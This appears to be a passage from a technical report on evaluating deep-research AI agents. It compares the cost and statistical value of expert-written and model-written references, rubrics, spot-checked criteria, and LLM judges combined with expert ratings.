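| Criteria written from scratch | About 11 tasks | Which unstated but expected points the agents miss | Whether experts prefer reports with higher totals |
| Review of model-extracted criteria | 100 tasks | Which of the checked points each report contains | Whether experts prefer reports with higher totals |
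| Ratings of four reports per task | 200 tasks, 1,200 pairs | How often a judge with a model-written reference agrees with experts | Whether an expert-written reference would do better |

Only the ratings measure agreement with experts, so a team that doesn't know how well its judge works should probably buy them first. The ratings could also show whether a cheap reference is better than none. If pairs from the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,200 pairs provide about as much information as 600 independent ones. Under the earlier assumptions about noisy experts and changed verdicts, the team could reliably detect a 7-point improvement in how often the judge picks the better report, but would detect a 5-point improvement slightly less than half the time.

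References have the advantage that a team can reuse them for every new agent, while ratings cover only the reports that experts have read.

To compare expert-written with model-written references, experts have to write references and rate reports on the same tasks. Detecting a measured difference of 5 points in agreement takes about 157 tasks with four reports each. Writing the references and having one expert rate each report would take about 1,800 hours, 87 percent of it spent writing. If the 5 points are a difference in how often the judge picks the truly better report, the study would take about 437 tasks and 5,000 hours. The labour reported for ResearchRubrics falls between these two totals.

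The computing costs are small by comparison. RACE's judge cost \$0.13 per query in 2025, so scoring the reports on 157 tasks against both kinds of reference would cost about \$160. Even at an assumed \$10 each, 157 model-written references would cost only about as much as 16 hours of expert time at \$100 an hour.

### Experts checking a model's draft

The cheapest way to use experts is to have a model write a draft for them to correct. In LiveResearchBench, GPT-5 turned each task into yes-or-no questions. For a task on the American market for business AI services, one question is whether the report gives the market's size for 2024 and 2025. Experts marked each question as appropriate, inappropriate, valid but unnecessary, or in need of changes. Two more groups checked their decisions.

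Wang and colleagues report near-perfect alignment between experts and their two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. An expert agreed with at least one judge on 98.3 percent of 300 questions about presentation and all 72 questions about coverage. But if two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them will match the expert whichever answer the expert gives. The expert also read the judges' reasons before choosing between the two judges.

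The separate figures are more informative. On presentation, the expert agreed with Gemini 95.0 percent of the time and with GPT-5 85.0 percent of the time, so the expert agreed with both about 82 percent of the time ($95.0 + 85.0 - 98.3$). The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, so on the remaining questions it usually gives half a mark, which matches neither a yes nor a no.

LiveResearchBench also uses model-written references. To score depth of analysis, the judges compare each report with one by Open Deep Research, an open-source agent running on GPT-5. On 40 comparisons where three judges agreed, an expert who hadn't seen their verdicts agreed with them 95 percent of the time. The judges were unanimous on 78.8 percent of comparisons, which suggests that an expert would agree with them on at least 75 percent of all comparisons. This is reasonable evidence that a model-written reference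 can work as a standard of comparison, but LiveResearchBench didn't test an expert-written one.

Sharma and colleagues object that experts who start from a model's draft may stay too close to it, but they didn't compare reviewed drafts with criteria written from scratch. They tested the opposite order, in which a model rewrote and expanded finished human criteria, and the judges' macro-F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because if the human labels referred to the original wording, a judge that correctly applied a stricter rewritten criterion would still disagree with them.

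The closest evidence on reference texts is the small gain Shi and colleagues got from editing GPT-4o's short answers. An expert editing a full report would probably fix false claims more reliably than omissions, because nothing in the draft points to a study it left out.

### Several references, or expert references for some tasks

*RubricAtlas* showed that rankings are more stable when they draw on several expert reports instead of one. Using three expert-written references per task would triple the writing time, while extra model-written ones cost little. But the model-written references may repeat the same mistakes, and Shi and colleagues gained little from using several of them for short answers.

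Another option is to buy expert-written references for a random subset of tasks and use model-written ones for the rest. Scoring the subset against both kinds of reference shows how much the scores depend on who wrote the reference. Suppose that on 30 tasks the expert-written references reduce one agent's lead over another by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval then extends about 2.2 points on either side of that average. This margin is larger than the 1.9-point gap between Gemini and OpenAI on DeepResearch Bench, so 30 tasks could reveal a large effect but couldn't settle a close ranking.

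If the team adjusts all its scores to match those from a subset of expert-written references, it is assuming that those references are better. To test that assumption, the team would need experts to rate a subset of the reports, because the references alone can't establish which scores are right.

### Rubrics learned from experts' choices

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses experts' choices between reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree made the choices, and three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs.

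During training, the model writes a rubric of weighted criteria for a task, and a judge uses it to score both reports. The main part of the reward is +1 if the report that most experts preferred scores higher, and −1 otherwise. Smaller parts depend on the rubric's format and on another model's rating of its quality.

The researchers then tested the rubrics on pairs they had kept out of training, about 565 if the split was exactly a tenth.

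| Method | Agreement with the experts' majority |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing directly, without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubrics by Qwen3-30B before training | 58.5% |
| Rubrics by Qwen3-30B after training | 65.7% |

This is the most direct evidence for any of the mixtures, because it compares total scores with experts' overall preferences. Human authorship alone isn't enough, since the general human-written rubric did no better than chance. The gain over GPT-5's rubrics is 4.9 points, or about 28 pairs. If correctness changed on 30 percent of pairs, a gain of that size would be barely statistically significant.

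A judge can match a panel's majority more often than experts match one another, so the 71.4 percent agreement between individual experts need not be the practical upper limit that the researchers describe for their method. If each expert picks the better report 83 percent of the time, which would fit that agreement rate, a judge as good as one expert would match the majority of three experts on about 78 percent of pairs, and a perfect judge would match it on 92 percent. Under that assumption, the learned rubrics are still well short of a single expert.

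Learning rubrics takes a lot of expert time at the start. At DeepResearch Bench's rate of 15 minutes per pair, nearly 17,000 judgments would take about 4,200 hours. The same time would cover writing ResearchRubrics' criteria for about 150 tasks, or reviewing model-extracted criteria for about 1,400. Learned rubrics are therefore hard to justify for one benchmark of 100 tasks, but they could be worthwhile for training agents on thousands of tasks. An agent trained with learned rubrics scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 43.4 for one trained with GPT-5's rubrics. An LLM judge produced those scores, so they don't show that experts would prefer the first agent's reports.

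### Criteria that experts only spot-check

*FinResearchBench II* uses experts only to check the judges. Models wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria based on ten agents' reports for each of 104 financial queries. A panel of three LLM judges then applied two filters:

- The judges had to agree unanimously on all ten reports for the query, which left 3,687 criteria.
- At least one report had to satisfy the criterion and at least one had to fail it, which left 2,600.

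Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, checked a sample of 4,052 verdicts. Checking every criterion against every report would have required 144,500 verdicts from each analyst, so the sample saved about 97 percent of that work.

Across the whole sample, the majority verdicts of the analysts and the judges agreed 90.42 percent of the time, which is strong evidence that the judges can apply such criteria. The paper emphasises a higher figure, 98.67 percent, but that covers only the 2,867 verdicts on which both panels were unanimous.

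But the filters may remove some of the best criteria. If all ten agents repeated a common mistake, every report would fail a criterion that requires the correction, so the second filter would delete it. The filters removed only 31 criteria because every report failed them, compared with 1,056 because every report satisfied them. The first number is probably low because criteria drawn from the agents' own reports rarely include anything all the agents missed. An expert could add those points.

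Criteria about insight may also be more likely to fail the first filter. When one model repeated its verdicts three times, the verdicts varied on 10.0 percent of the insight criteria and 6.9 percent of those about following instructions.

Removing any one of the three judges hardly changed the final ranking of agents (Spearman correlation of at least 0.988). The analysts didn't rank the reports themselves, so the ranking may be stable without matching their preferences.

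### How far a judge can stretch expert ratings

A team can also combine many cheap verdicts from a judge with a few expert ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many expert verdicts this can save. Let $s$ be 1 if the expert's verdict favours the agent and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the judge's verdict. With $N$ verdicts from the judge alone and $n$ cases that both have judged, the corrected estimate of the agent's average score is

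$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde{s}_j).$$

The first part is the judge's average, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error. In a refined version, the weight on the judge depends on how informative its verdicts are. The correction can multiply the value of the expert verdicts by at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts. Extra verdicts from the judge can't raise this limit.

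Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The factor is then at most 2, so the method can save at most half of the expert verdicts.

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 80 percent of the time. In the best case, the judge errs only by rejecting correct answers. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.375, and 100 expert verdicts combined with the judge's are as informative as 160 expert verdicts alone. If the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, the combination is only as informative as 116. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 80 percent of the time, but its verdicts add no information.

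The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, cases chosen at random, and a method that is correct on average for any judge. It does not rule out larger savings when judging is much easier than the task itself or when a team can train a specialised judge. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the factor was usually below 2 and exceeded 2 mainly when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts saved more, but the factor stayed below 2 for the strongest models.

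The condition about the judge's accuracy often doesn't hold for research reports. In pairwise comparisons, a model's success rate is the share it wins, so an agent that wins half has a success rate of 50 percent, below the 71 percent agreement of RACE's judge. The formula for $\tau$ still applies, but it gives a smaller saving. If wins are balanced and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, a judge with agreement $a$ has $\rho = 2a - 1$. A judge with 71 percent agreement therefore makes 100 expert verdicts as useful as about 121. Making them as useful as 200 would take about 85 percent agreement.

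Disagreement among experts lowers the limit further. If an expert picks the better report 80 percent of the time, even a perfect judge agrees with that expert on only 80 percent of pairs, so 100 expert verdicts are worth at most 156.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much expert time a better reference saves. Suppose an expert-written reference raises the judge's agreement from 71 to 76 percent. To match the precision of 300 expert verdicts used without a judge, a team would then need about 219 expert verdicts per agent instead of 247. At a quarter of an hour each, the 28 saved verdicts amount to about 7 hours, less than the 10 hours assumed for writing one reference. A team with a benchmark of 100 such references would have to evaluate more than 140 agents before the time saved on ratings exceeded the time spent writing. Teams that collect no expert ratings for new agents have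 a stronger reason to invest in better references, because they rely on the judge's verdicts without correction.
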